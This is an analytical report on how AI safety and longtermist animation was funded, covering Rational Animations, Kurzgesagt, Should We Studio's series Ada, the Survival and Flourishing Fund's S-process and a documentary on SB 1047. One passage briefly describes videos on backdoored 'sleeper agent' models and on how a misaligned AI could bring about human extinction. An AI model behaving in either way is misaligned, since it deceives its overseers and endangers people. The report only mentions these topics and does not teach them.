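The services the studio now offers clients give a good idea of how it makes its own videos. Writer lists writing, storyboarding, visual development, animation, editing and compositing, and production management. A scriptwriter first turns research into an explanation or a story. Artists sketch the script shot by shot as a storyboard and design the characters and settings. Animators then make the pictures move, and editors combine the layers of artwork and match them to the narration and music.

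In later comments, Writer said that scripts and storyboards go through several rounds of feedback. It makes sense to do most of the checking at these stages, because correcting a sentence takes minutes, whereas a mistake found later may force the animators to redo a scene.

The channel had 46 videos in April 2025. Dividing the studio's grants by that number gives about $95,500 per video, close to one commenter's guess of $100,000. This estimate is rough because some of the 46 were the founder's old videos, which cost the funders nothing, and the grant total is from five months later, when the studio had published more. It also leaves out any income from clients. Still, a full animated video is unlikely to have cost far less than $100,000, given how much of the output came from a team of nine or more.

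The animation improved as the budget grew. In 2021 Shlegeris ranked the channel well below Miles's. Four years later Michael Trazzi told Abramovitch that Rational Animations was tied with AI in Context as the best-produced channel in the comparison. Trazzi had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, although he was also arguing that Abramovitch had undervalued some channels, including his own.

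### What the studio spends on words

In 2022 the studio held a contest for scripts of up to 2,500 words on subjects that matter to the long-term future, such as risks to human survival. It offered to pick up to four winners, possibly more, and pay each $5,000. It said it might also make videos from the scripts and hire their writers. People could also earn $500 by suggesting a suitable existing piece.

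Under the studio's instructions, entrants had to give a source for every claim and concentrate on the few points a viewer needs to understand the subject. They were to write for very intelligent people who knew nothing about it, and to explain difficult ideas instead of simplifying them. The studio welcomed stories as well as explanations.

One reader thought the prize was too small. He argued that the script matters more than the animation, and preferred the channel's video promoting the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* to one by Kurzgesagt, which he presumed had used a larger and more expensive team. He also pointed out that the author of the best script might earn nothing, because the studio reserved the right to award no prizes.

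Writer agreed that the expected reward might be low, but left the prize unchanged while he waited to see what people sent. He later removed the deadline. He confirmed that the studio spent far less on scripts than on animation and said this would remain true as the team grew, because animation is "just way costlier". He expected writing's share of the budget to rise a little and hoped to hire more scriptwriters and eventually a fact-checker.

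The reader's case for spending more on scripts is strong. If a video cost about $100,000, doubling a $5,000 prize would add only 5% to the cost, and good animation cannot fix a confused or mistaken explanation. Lack of money was probably not the only thing holding the studio back, since Open Philanthropy's grants were specifically for animation costs.

The studio also tried paying people to criticise a script before production. Jamie Wahls and Arthur Frost wrote the screenplay, an episodic science fiction comedy about different ways AI could go wrong. *RA Bounty: Looking for Feedback on Screenplay about AI Risk* offered $500 for criticism that led them to rewrite at least two episodes from scratch, and $100 for smaller changes that made the story more credible or entertaining. Paying for criticism according to how much it changes the draft is a cheap way to find serious faults early, though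 the writers had to decide which criticisms were worth a rewrite.

One reader responded to the plan by asking who the series was for, what each episode was supposed to achieve and whether the videos would ask viewers to do anything. A capacity-building funder would need answers to much the same questions.

### From grabby aliens to AI

The studio's subjects changed considerably as it grew. After the trials of 2021, it made two videos on the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, which estimates how common expanding alien civilisations are and when humanity might meet them. Writer reported that YouTube was recommending one of them, which brought in the kind of audience his paid advertisements had failed to attract.

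It also made *How to Take Over the Universe (in Three Easy Steps)* and *The Most Important Century: The Animation*, which is based on essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, arguing that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. Open Philanthropy was therefore funding a channel that popularised the views of one of its leaders. It had funded the channel before that video came out, so the choice to adapt the essays may simply reflect beliefs that the channel's founder and the funder already shared.

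By 2025, most of the videos Writer announced on LessWrong were about AI. One explained scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Another covered research by the AI company Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a particular signal appears. Others discussed when AI would automate all mental work and described, step by step, how a misaligned AI could lead to human extinction. In April 2025, the channel described itself as "particularly focused" on AI safety and alignment.

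Open Philanthropy's grants had always been broad enough in purpose to cover both the early and later subjects, so the studio could make this change without asking for different terms. A funder mainly interested in AI risk would have gotten more of what it wanted from the later grants than from the first ones.

### The ControlAI video

The studio made *What if AI Just Keeps Getting Smarter?* (2025) with ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to restrict development of the most powerful AI systems. The video ends with a call to action that sends viewers to ControlAI. This was a considerable change from 2021, when Writer was reluctant even to link to a discussion forum.

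A LessWrong reader objected to the ending and said it might betray viewers' trust. Writer partly agreed. He wrote that a general section on what viewers could do would have been more likely to "stand the test of time", because it would not depend on one organisation's reputation or on how useful a particular action seemed at that moment. He then asked whether the reader distrusted ControlAI specifically or would have objected to any organisation.

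The objection is stronger for an animated video than for most other forms of campaigning, because people may still be watching an expensive cartoon years after the campaign it supports has changed its demands or ended. But a specific request gives people something to do while they are still interested, and without one Miles's viewers often did nothing. The studio chose to include a request for the chance of an immediate response, even though the video might go out of date sooner.

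Parts of a script can also become outdated before the animation is finished. In another reply, apparently about the same video, Writer admitted that the studio had written a passage before the Chinese company DeepSeek became a "top lab" and had failed to update it. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. A presenter could have fixed the passage by recording one new sentence, but an animation studio may also have to change the pictures.

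Review does not catch every technical error either. Readers criticised one script's treatment of what Writer called "the UAT", presumably the universal approximation theorem, a result about the functions that neural networks can represent. He eventually agreed that the critics were broadly right and called it an honest mistake, although the script's main author still disagreed with them. The studio's rounds of feedback had not settled the point before publication, and even an agreed correction is hard to make once a video is out.

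### Clients, advertising and 2026

The studio now sells its services to other organisations. It will produce a whole animation or handle any single stage of one, and it also offers to summarise research and write explanations, stories or screenplays. When a reader asked whether it would specialise in a particular kind of client, Writer said it had no plans to. He did not give the studio's prices or say how much outside work it had found. The channel was already advertising these services in April 2025.

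Selling animation lets a studio keep a trained team together between grants, but it also takes artists' time away from videos about AI safety. A funder that pays for "animation costs" would want to know how the studio divides the team's time and wages between the work it sells and the AI safety videos, particularly after a large cut to its grant.

Advertising brings in very little compared with grants. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* puts the channel's total at 34.2 million views, 73% of them on long videos and the rest on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical clips. At the $3 to $10 per 1,000 views that Drew Spartz gave for long videos, the channel would have earned roughly $75,000 to $250,000 from them over its lifetime, or 2% to 6% of its grants. Shorts would add almost nothing. OutlierKit's estimate of current income is far lower, at $70 to $228 a month. OutlierKit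 generates these estimates with AI from public data, so they could be well off, but advertising could support a team of forty only if they were too low by a factor of hundreds.

OutlierKit's analysis is undated, but it reports an average of 6,300 views a day over the channel's lifetime, which would put it in the summer of 2026 if the average counts from the opening of the account in 2011. By then the channel had 470,000 subscribers, about a third more than in April 2025, and 118 videos, up from 46. Most of the new videos are probably Shorts, unless the two sites count videos differently, because a studio that had made fewer than 46 animated videos in four years is unlikely to have made another 72 at full length in little over a year.

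The 2024 grant covered two years, ending around February 2026. Even after the cut, it provided nearly $750,000 a year, about 270 times the highest annual advertising income that OutlierKit's estimate implies.

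## Kurzgesagt and Should We Studio: Open Philanthropy's other animation money

Open Philanthropy backed three animation studios in three consecutive months. Its first two grants to Rational Animations, in November 2021, totaled $285,000. In December it agreed to a contract worth about nine times that amount with Kurzgesagt, a German studio with one of the largest science channels on YouTube. In January 2022 it awarded $2,320,000 to Should We Studio, a new company that was still planning its first series.

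Kurzgesagt could release a finished video to millions of subscribers immediately. Should We Studio had an experienced founder but no channel, and Open Philanthropy was paying it to hire a team and produce animation before anyone knew where people would watch it. The table lists all known awards to both.

| Date | Studio | Amount | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Kurzgesagt | €2,413,800 ($2,649,936) | Two-year contract | Videos and translation |
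| January 2022 | Should We Studio | $2,320,000 | Two-year grant | Animated videos |
| March 2022 | Kurzgesagt | €2,658,344 (about $2,978,000) | Contract | Short videos for TikTok and YouTube Shorts |
| May 2023 | Kurzgesagt | €1,600,000 (about $1,700,000) | Contract | Videos |
| October 2023 | Should We Studio | $245,000 | Exit grant | Animated videos |

Kurzgesagt's contracts total €6,672,144, or about $7.33 million at the exchange rates Open Philanthropy used. That is more than two and a half times what Open Philanthropy awarded Rational Animations, counting that studio's 2024 grant at its reduced value. Open Philanthropy awarded Should We Studio $2,565,000, slightly less than it awarded Rational Animations, but gave nearly all of it in a single award at the start.

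### What Kurzgesagt agreed to make

Philipp Dettmer started Kurzgesagt in Munich in 2013, soon after leaving university, and ten years later had a team of about seventy. By mid-2026 its English channel had 25.6 million subscribers and 3.9 billion views. Its videos cover subjects including biology, space, history and philosophy, all in the same bright, flat style of animation.

Under the first contract, Kurzgesagt was to make videos on subjects relevant to effective altruism and to improving humanity's long-run future. It also intended to translate existing videos into several other languages. Open Philanthropy did not publish how it divided the money between new videos and translations. The translated videos would mostly be ordinary science videos, so part of the contract paid to spread material unrelated to the funder's aims.

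The second contract, the largest of the three, was even less restrictive. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content* says that only "some" of the short videos would feature effective altruism or the long-run future. Kurzgesagt could use the rest for whatever it liked. The entry doesn't give a number of videos or an end date.

A funder interested in catastrophic risks might still have good reason to pay for general science in new formats and languages. Viewers who come to Kurzgesagt for black holes or the immune system are already in the audience when it publishes a video about the future of humanity. The studio might also have been slow to fund this work itself, since advertising on short clips seldom earns enough to pay for careful animation. Kurzgesagt now reaches more than 25 million people in nine languages, according to *Let's create together!*, its page for prospective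 sponsors. Open Philanthropy's money probably helped with some of those languages, but the studio was already publishing in German, with public funding, years earlier.

The third contract returned to videos on effective altruism and the long-run future, with no mention of translation or short clips. Longterm Wiki's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content* dates it to May 2023, about seven months before the first contract's two-year term was due to end. The third contract was a third smaller than the first, and Open Philanthropy classed it as capacity building, like its grants to much smaller channels.

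### Contracts and editorial control

Open Philanthropy described all three Kurzgesagt awards as contractor agreements but did not explain why it chose that form. A funder that uses a contract instead of a grant is buying work rather than supporting the recipient's own project, and the two sides can agree in advance on subjects, quantities and dates.

One likely reason is that Kurzgesagt is a private company that makes videos for outside organisations as part of its ordinary business. It invites sponsors to cover a video's production costs in return for a credit, and has done this with the Red Cross and an EU research project. A contract suits that arrangement. But being a company doesn't fully explain the use of a contract, because Should We Studio was also a production company and received a grant. Open Philanthropy also paid Gaëtan Selle, an individual, through a $50,000 contract for videos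 in French about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be one of our main moral priorities.

Selle and Should We Studio received funding through an open call for outreach projects, as Rational Animations did for its first grants. Open Philanthropy mentioned no such call in its entries for Kurzgesagt, so it may have negotiated with Kurzgesagt directly. That would also make a contract more natural.

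The published entries do not mention editorial control. Claire Zabel, who investigated the first award for Open Philanthropy, reviewed its public description but did not write it, and Kurzgesagt's staff checked it before publication. The staff's check gave the studio some influence over how the funder described their relationship, but it does not show who had final approval of scripts.

In January 2023, Kurzgesagt responded to public criticism of its funding by saying that every deal it signs rules out editorial influence from sponsors and donors. That is compatible with a contract for videos on particular subjects, since Open Philanthropy could have agreed on the subjects and left the research, argument and script to the studio. Even so, choosing subjects for a channel with millions of subscribers gives a funder considerable power, and a studio that hopes for another contract has some reason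 to please its client without being told to.

### Very little of it was demonstrably about AI

None of the three entries for Kurzgesagt mentions AI, whereas Open Philanthropy's entries for Rational Animations list "AI and AI risk" first among the subjects it was paying for. The public evidence therefore doesn't confirm that any of the $7.33 million went to videos about AI.

The true share is probably higher, since AI is one of the main subjects of discussion among people concerned with humanity's long-run future. Kurzgesagt has made at least one long video about AI, *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?*, but neither the grant entries nor the studio's sponsorship page links it to Open Philanthropy. The sponsorship page lists Open Philanthropy as a partner without naming the videos it supported.

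One video on the same page does closely fit the contracts. Kurzgesagt says *The Last Human on Earth* is about short-term thinking and the possibility that we live at an extremely critical moment in history, which is a central argument of longtermism. The studio names its partners on the page's other two videos, one about a nuclear strike on a city and one about simplification in its own work, but names none for this one. The video is a good candidate for one that Open Philanthropy funded, though its stated theme is the future in general.

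Even if the contracts did pay for *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?*, the video may have used only a small share of the money. Rational Animations' videos seem to have cost about $100,000 each, and Kurzgesagt has a larger team. If one of Kurzgesagt's long videos costs between $100,000 and $300,000, it would account for roughly 1% to 4% of the three contracts. AI could have taken up a large part of the money only if it was the subject of most of the funded videos or short clips.

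Most of the $7.33 million paid for science communication and videos about effective altruism, with an unknown amount about AI, so counting all of it as spending on AI safety video would be a mistake.

### What a view on Kurzgesagt might have cost

Without a list of funded videos, nobody outside the two organisations can work out the actual cost per view, but the channel's totals allow an estimate of views for a typical long video. The English channel has 3.9 billion views across a little over 350 videos, or about 11 million each. This average includes short clips and is raised by older hits, such as a coronavirus video with 89 million views, so a newer video might get half the average.

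If a video costs $100,000 to $300,000 and gets 5.5 to 11 million views, each view costs about 1 to 5 cents. This estimate assumes that the funder paid the full production cost and that the videos it chose were about as popular as the channel's others. It excludes views on the foreign-language channels, which would lower the cost per view.

The short-form contract should be considered separately because a view of a clip may last only seconds. The clips would have needed about 298 million views to bring the cost down to 1 cent per view, equivalent to about twelve views for each of the English channel's subscribers.

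These prices look low partly because Kurzgesagt had spent more than eight years building its audience before Open Philanthropy arrived, so the funder reached existing subscribers by paying for a video's production. Without this funding, the channel would have published other videos instead, so the contracts probably added few views to Kurzgesagt as a whole. Their main effect was to get more people to watch videos about the long-run future instead of another subject, such as dinosaurs. If Kurzgesagt would have covered the same subjects anyway, the contracts had even less effect.

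### Should We Studio and *Ada*

Elizabeth Cox founded Should We Studio after working as senior editorial producer at TED-Ed, TED's educational video arm, where she wrote and edited scripts for more than 200 animated videos. She told 80,000 Hours in a podcast interview that the animated short *World of Tomorrow* first interested her in the ethics of new technology. In early 2020 she read *The Precipice*, philosopher Toby Ord's book on risks to human survival, which pushed her to start the company.

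The studio made one known series, *Ada*, in five episodes of 10 or 11 minutes. Ada is a recent graduate with a dull job in a public library and a grumpy boss. In each episode she imagines living in a future changed by a different technology or policy, then returns to the library less certain than before. The subjects are the collapse of civilisation, payment for kidney donors, artificial wombs, superintelligent AI, and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and could be used to wipe out a species.

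One episode in five is about AI. That episode was first titled *Should we create superintelligent AI?* In it, Ada imagines what an AI librarian could do, according to the description reposted in ASTROCOHORS CLUB's *Should we create superintelligent AI?* (2025). Cox called the plot a "boring apocalypse", in which people with good intentions put AI to mundane uses and things go badly wrong anyway. She wrote it for a viewer who knows a little about AI safety and doubts some of its claims.

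Open Philanthropy said both grants were meant to introduce viewers to "effective altruism and related concepts", but Cox told 80,000 Hours that *Ada* was "not meant to be an introduction to EA or convert people to EA", though she saw a lot of overlap. She wanted people who found these subjects strange or off-putting to take them seriously, and she deliberately avoided judging any of the technologies.

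The words "related concepts" are broad enough to cover all five subjects, so Cox did not necessarily depart from the terms of the grant. Still, an episode that never mentions effective altruism and asks nothing of viewers seems unlikely to bring many of them into a community. Cox reasoned that a story rarely changes someone's life by itself, but it can make an idea less strange, and another book or film some years later may persuade them to act on it.

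Cox had some evidence for parts of this. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. She also cited a study of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's climate change documentary, which found that purchases of carbon offsets rose within 10 miles of cinemas showing it. She acknowledged weaknesses in this research. The film study also has limited relevance to *Ada*, because Gore's film had an enormous release and its audiences could easily find something to buy or do about climate change.

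Her better evidence came from her old job at TED-Ed, where she had tried several ways of making videos about media literacy, including games and jokes about clickbait, and few people watched. When she used a character to teach the subject, a demon who travels through history correcting bad arguments, she got two or three times as many views. This compares only a handful of videos on one channel, but it is directly relevant to the choice to build an educational series around a character.

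### Where the $2.6 million went

*Ada* cost far more per episode than Rational Animations' videos. If Open Philanthropy's two grants paid for the whole series and nothing else, each episode cost $513,000, more than five times the rough average for Rational Animations. The series has about 54 minutes of finished animation, so that is roughly $47,000 a minute. Other donors may have contributed, since Cox did not name the series' funders in the interview and said fundraising could have been a full-time job for one person. On the other hand, the grants also paid for setting up a company and developing scripts that never became episodes.

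The figures partly reflect how Cox chose to make the series. She wanted every episode to have its own imagined world with new colours, costumes and characters, so the artists could reuse relatively little. They painted the backgrounds in 2D and built the characters as 3D computer models. Each model needed a digital skeleton, limits on how its joints could bend, and controls for the animators. Preparing a model takes a long time, but an animator can then pose the figure without redrawing it in every frame.

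For the first episode, the studio used these models only in the library and drew the characters in Ada's imagination by hand. Production fell so far behind schedule and over budget that Cox had to abandon the hand-drawn parts partway through. The team then redesigned all of the imagined characters and rebuilt them as 3D models. Cox was not sure the change had worked until well into the third episode, which came in slightly under budget. She blamed the original decision on the team's attachment to hand-drawn animation.

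The studio also re-rendered the drawn outlines in the first two episodes after improving its technique, according to *From the Apocalypse to Organ Sales*, an article by Chaos, the company whose software the studio used. These costs are typical of a team making its first series together. A funder paying Kurzgesagt avoided them because that studio had settled its style and methods years earlier.

Cox did much of the writing, directing and fundraising while running the company. She tried out several writers but could not find one who suited the series. She said that almost everyone on the team was doing three jobs, and that the animators had the highest daily quota any of them had worked under. The budget looked large compared with those of other AI safety videos, but the studio was making something closer to television.

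### Finding an audience

Some of Cox's advisers recommended spending the grant on pitching ideas to broadcasters until one bought a show. Others told her that it was extremely rare to have enough money to make a whole series while keeping creative control, and that she should make it first and worry about distribution later. She followed the latter advice, although what she feared most was finishing a series that nobody watched.

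She made the episodes a length that would suit both television and YouTube. She decided against opening her own channel because she knew from TED-Ed how much work it takes to build a following. She also thought a series could easily go unnoticed on a streaming service such as Netflix, which promotes its own productions first. *Ada* went to her former employer's YouTube channel.

Animation Magazine's *Future Quest* (2025) announced the premiere for 28 January 2025, but TheTVDB's *How to survive the apocalypse* (2025), an entry in a television episode database, gives 30 January for the first episode. The second, *Would you sell your kidney for $100,000?*, followed a week later, and the last, *Which species would you get rid of?*, came out on 27 February. If the database's numbering is complete, *Ada* supplied five of the nine videos TED-Ed published over those four weeks, so TED-Ed evidently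 gave it a prominent place.

So the new studio also ended up relying on an audience that somebody else had built. Open Philanthropy might have reached the same viewers more cheaply by paying TED-Ed for five videos about emerging technology, much as it paid Kurzgesagt, but Cox would have given up some of the control that let her make *Ada* so unusual.

Chaos wrote that *Ada* reached "an audience of over 21 million". This is more likely to be the number of TED-Ed subscribers than the number of people who watched the series, so it can't be used to calculate a cost per view. Cox's earlier work is a better guide. Her 200 or so videos for TED-Ed had received "hundreds of millions" of views by late 2024, or an average of between 1 million and 5 million per video. People had spent more than 10,000 years watching them, or about 5.3 billion minutes. That would be more than five minutes per view even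 if the videos had a billion views in total, so the average number of views per video is probably towards the upper end of the range.

If each episode of *Ada* did as well, the series would have between 5 and 25 million views. At $2,565,000, each view would have cost between 10 and 51 cents, at least twice the highest estimate for Kurzgesagt. The earlier videos have been gaining views for years, so *Ada* may take a long time to reach even the lower total. If all five episodes had a million views between them, each view would have cost $2.57. The series would need about 51 million views, or more than 10 million per episode, to bring the cost down to 5 cents per view.

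BetaSeries lists the fourth episode as *Can we actually control superintelligent AI?* instead of using its original title. YouTube channels often change titles to attract more viewers, and TED-Ed may have changed this one for that reason.

Some evidence suggests that people liked the series. It won Best Animated Series at the Portland Festival of Cinema, Animation & Technology and an award at the Raw Science Film Festival, according to Bubbleblabber's *All Episodes Of ‘Ada’ debuts on TED-Ed* (2025). At one screening, Cox heard the people in front of her arguing about artificial wombs as the credits rolled, which was the reaction she had hoped for. But festival juries judge craft, and festival audiences have already chosen to watch animation, so neither the awards nor the argument shows a funder whether *Ada* led anyone to start working on catastrophic risks.

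Cox argued that low view counts or a lack of awards would not prove the series had failed, since so much depends on luck and the series might still affect people who saw it. She is right that a few viewers can matter a great deal. But almost any result would be consistent with her argument, and a funder needs some way to decide whether to pay for more.

Her interviewer, Keiran Harris, kept wondering as he watched who the series was for. The tone seemed to suit teenagers, but the gene drive episode mentioned CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, as though viewers already knew what it was. Cox defined her audience as "any curious person", especially people in their teens and early twenties, and thought that focusing too closely on an audience harms creative work. She agreed that the gene drive episode had been the hardest to keep free of jargon. Robert Miles had a much narrower group in mind when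 he applied for his first grant, which made it easier for his funder to judge whether he was reaching the right people.

### The exit grant

Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding the studio more than a year before *Ada* premiered. It made the $245,000 award, which Good Ventures lists as an exit grant, in October 2023. An exit grant is usually a final payment that gives an organisation time to finish its work or find other support. At the rate of the first grant, this one would have lasted about two and a half months.

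The series' YouTube audience therefore did not affect the decision. Open Philanthropy gave no public reason for it. Early production trouble may have counted against the studio, and funding in this field had become scarcer after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy may also have wanted videos more directly about AI. Four months after the exit grant, it announced €2,740,000 for Rational Animations, whose grants explicitly covered AI and AI risk. It later halved that award.

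It is unclear whether Should We Studio still operates. In March 2025 Bubbleblabber still described Cox as the founder of an independent production company. Before the release she had ideas for further episodes, including one on copying a human brain into a computer, but she had also said that writing a novel alone sounded great. A second series would need new funding, because the first appeared free on another organisation's channel and left the studio with no subscribers of its own. Kurzgesagt was in a much safer position when its contracts ended. Sponsors and grants had provided only 24% of its income between 2020 and 2022, and most of the rest came from its viewers through merchandise, crowdfunding and advertising.

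## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund: grants chosen by individuals

At Open Philanthropy, a video grant usually needed the backing of an investigator and then of senior staff. Individuals have more say at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Manifund, where one person who strongly believes in a project can get it funded even if others think it is a poor choice.

SFF has recommended almost nothing for video directly, although having individuals choose grants might seem to favour video-makers, whose work is hard to judge by research standards. If any of its money reached Robert Miles's channel, it did so through the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Manifund has been more useful to individual creators. Its best-documented video project is a film that cost almost three times its original budget.

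### How the S-process works

AI safety researcher Andrew Critch developed the S-process with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager who wrote up Miles's first two grants. The "S" stands for "simulation". Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* and its announcements of later rounds describe roughly these steps:

1. Organisations apply. SFF can pay some of them an advance, called a speculation grant, before the round finishes.
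2. The funders agree on a panel of recommenders, usually six, who read the applications.
3. Each recommender states how much the first dollar to an applicant would be worth, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more.
4. The funders make similar statements about the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs.
5. The simulation hands out the budget in small steps. At each step, a recommender gives the next slice to whichever applicant they value most at that point.
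6. The recommenders discuss the results, vote on which applications to talk about next, and revise their figures.
7. The funders make final adjustments and decide whether to follow the recommendations.

Suppose a funder has $40,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. A video channel and a research group apply. Ana values the first dollar to the channel at 10 points and the first dollar to the research group at 8. Ben gives the channel 0, because he thinks videos do no good, and the research group 9.

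For simplicity, every score falls in a straight line and reaches zero when the applicant has $100,000. After the channel has received *x* thousand dollars, Ana values the next dollar to it at 10 × (1 − *x*/100).

The simulation alternates between the two recommenders, $1,000 at a time. Ana gives her first $1,000 to the channel, and Ben gives his to the research group. They continue until each applicant has $20,000. By then Ana's score has dropped to 8 for the channel and 6.4 for the research group, so she never has a reason to switch.

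If the funder averaged the scores instead, the channel would start at 5 and the research group at 8.5. The research group would still score 5.1 after receiving the whole $40,000, so the channel would get nothing.

| | Video channel | Research group |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's value for the first dollar | 10 | 8 |
| Ben's value for the first dollar | 0 | 9 |
| Award under the S-process | $20,000 | $20,000 |
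| Award if the funder averaged the scores | $0 | $40,000 |

Ben's zero does not cancel Ana's 10, though he can try to change her mind in the discussion or persuade the funder to trust her less. SFF says in its announcements that the system favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund".

Funding rounds have produced awards despite strong objections. In 2025, at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but the recommended amount was still $667,000.

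In 2024 SFF added a simulated recommender, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose figures are the mean of everyone else's. It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended that year and $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in 2025, or about a tenth each time, while the rest still depended on individual recommenders.

### SFF's awards, round by round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $2.01 million in its first round, in late 2019, and about $5.4 million more in two rounds in 2020, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Its eight general rounds from 2021 to 2025 totaled about $134 million. The tables for those eight rounds list no YouTube channel, animation studio or film-maker as a recipient.

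The table below lists the awards that come closest. Tallinn was the donor for all of them.

| Round | Total | Closest awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | $9.8 million | LTFF, $675,000 |
| 2021, second half | $9.6 million | LTFF, $1,417,000; Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, $699,000 |
| 2022, first half | $8.1 million | None |
| 2022, second half | $10 million | None |
| 2023, first half | $21 million | None |
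| 2023, second half | $21.3 million | "Miles AI Safety Info", $97,000; "Stampy's AI Safety Info", $99,000; LTFF, $761,659 |
| 2024 | $19.9 million | AI Safety Info, $60,000; CeSIA, $48,000; Manifund, $90,000 |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | None |

Rational Animations does not appear in any of these rounds. SFF's tables contain no evidence that Tallinn was one of the studio's unidentified donors, but they do not entirely rule it out. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains that any recommender could keep an award off the endorsed list in the first half of 2021. In 2024, SFF also set up a committee to make grants on its own initiative, outside the S-process.

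The two 2023 awards for "AI Safety Info" came from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran alongside SFF's round and whose largest funder was Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) included Lightspeed's awards at Tallinn's request. Many Lightspeed entries combine an applicant's surname with a short description, such as "Filan AI Risk Podcast" ($2,200), so "Miles AI Safety Info" was probably Robert Miles's application for the website AISafety.info.

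On that reading, Tallinn supported Miles's website but not his channel. However, the announcement gave no purpose for either award, so some of the $97,000 could have paid for Miles's own time. Lightspeed paid in two stages, with $75,000 of the "Stampy" award in the first and all $97,000 of the other award in the second. If both awards were paid in full, the website received $196,000, nearly two-thirds of what the LTFF gave Miles over more than four years.

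The website received more in 2024. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $47,000, but the site had already received a speculation grant of $60,000, and under SFF's rules the larger figure stands. The simulated average recommender accounted for $23,000 of the $47,000, more than any of the three panels. This suggests that several recommenders mildly liked the site but none was very keen on it, which is a weak position in a system that favors projects with enthusiastic recommenders. The 2025 table does not list the site under its own name, and the site ran short of money around then.

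Manifund's $90,000 shows the opposite pattern. All of it came from recommenders on the main panel, and the simulated average contributed nothing.

### Why SFF funded so little video

The tables list only successful applicants, so they don't show whether recommenders rejected video-makers or hardly any applied. SFF did support other public outreach. In early 2022, for example, it recommended $44,000 for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about threats to human survival (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022).

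SFF's rules probably put off some individual creators. It makes grants to existing charities and directs smaller projects without an institution to a sister programme. A charity can, however, receive the money on an individual's behalf. In 2025 SFF recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, as the receiving charity. A YouTuber could do the same but would first have to find a willing charity, which should have been easier for Rational Animations, an established studio, than for a creator working alone.

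The main panel's six recommenders in 2025 included Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast Cognitive Revolution and knows online media well. That year SFF introduced matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to match money that an applicant raises elsewhere. The algorithm gave applicants a better evaluation if they accepted one. Matching might suit a channel whose viewers already donate, but none of the 29 pledges went to one.

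SFF could still fund video in its 2026 rounds. According to Granted AI, applications for the main round closed on 22 April. It also reports that SFF accepts incorporated companies as well as charities, and that more than 95% of applicants receive the speculation grant they need to enter. Needing that grant is therefore not much of an obstacle for a channel that has set up a company.

### Tallinn's money at the LTFF

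Tallinn's clearest connection to AI safety video is through his funding of the LTFF. In early 2021 the LTFF asked SFF for between $1 million and $1.5 million to fill a budget gap, according to EA Funds. The S-process recommended $675,000 from Tallinn, which the LTFF listed as received in its report on grants through July 2021. In the next round, the S-process recommended another $1,417,000, the largest award in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

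These awards came between the LTFF's September 2020 and January 2022 grants to Miles. Both awards were for general support, so none of the money was earmarked for video. It went into the same pool as other donations, and the LTFF's managers decided how to spend it.

Tallinn's two awards total $2,092,000, or between 26% and 70% of the $3 million to $8 million that the LTFF expected to spend in 2021. If the same proportion applied to Miles's $82,000 grant in January 2022, roughly $21,000 to $57,000 of it was Tallinn's money. This estimate assumes that the second award arrived in time and that the LTFF's spending stayed within its forecast.

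By this route, Tallinn relied on SFF's recommenders, who relied on the LTFF's managers, who chose Miles, so Tallinn never had to decide whether YouTube videos were worth funding. Habryka helped design the S-process, was a recommender in both 2021 rounds and was one of the LTFF's managers. Recommenders who declare a conflict of interest can answer questions about an applicant but can't direct money to it. If that rule applied in both rounds, other recommenders directed the money to the LTFF.

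SFF and Lightspeed together listed $761,659 for the LTFF in the second half of 2023, probably too late to help pay for the grant Miles received that July. Tallinn's $699,000 for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund did not pay for that fund's grant to Rational Animations, because the fund made the grant months before the round that recommended the money.

### Regranting on Manifund

Manifund has no panel, and each regrantor decides alone how to spend their budget. Applicants describe their projects on public pages, where other people can ask questions or add money. In the example above, Ana would send her $20,000 to the video channel without a simulation or any discussion with Ben.

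A creator backed by one regrantor can start work without waiting for an annual round. None of the regrantor's colleagues has to review the budget or schedule, although visitors to the project's page may raise doubts. When several people contribute at different times, the creator may begin before knowing how much money the project will receive, as largely happened with Michaël Trazzi's documentary on SB 1047.

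### The SB 1047 documentary

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to follow safety protocols and held them accountable for certain failures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Trazzi began filming around that time and interviewed both supporters and opponents of the bill.

Trazzi planned an hour-long documentary about SB-1047 that would take six weeks and cost $55,000, and he hoped for 100,000 views within two months. The finished film is half an hour long, and it took 27 weeks and cost $157,000, according to *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary* (Trazzi, 2025).

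Trazzi set out the accounts in Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*. He received about $143,000:

- $119,000 from the main Manifund grant
- $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI
- $4,000 that regrantor Ryan Kidd had given him for another project

That left him about $14,000 short. His own pay was also roughly $14,000, about 9% of the spending, so if he covered the shortfall himself, he directed the film for almost nothing. He had budgeted $15,000 for ten weeks of his time, or $1,500 a week. Spread over 27 weeks, his actual pay was about $520 a week before any shortfall.

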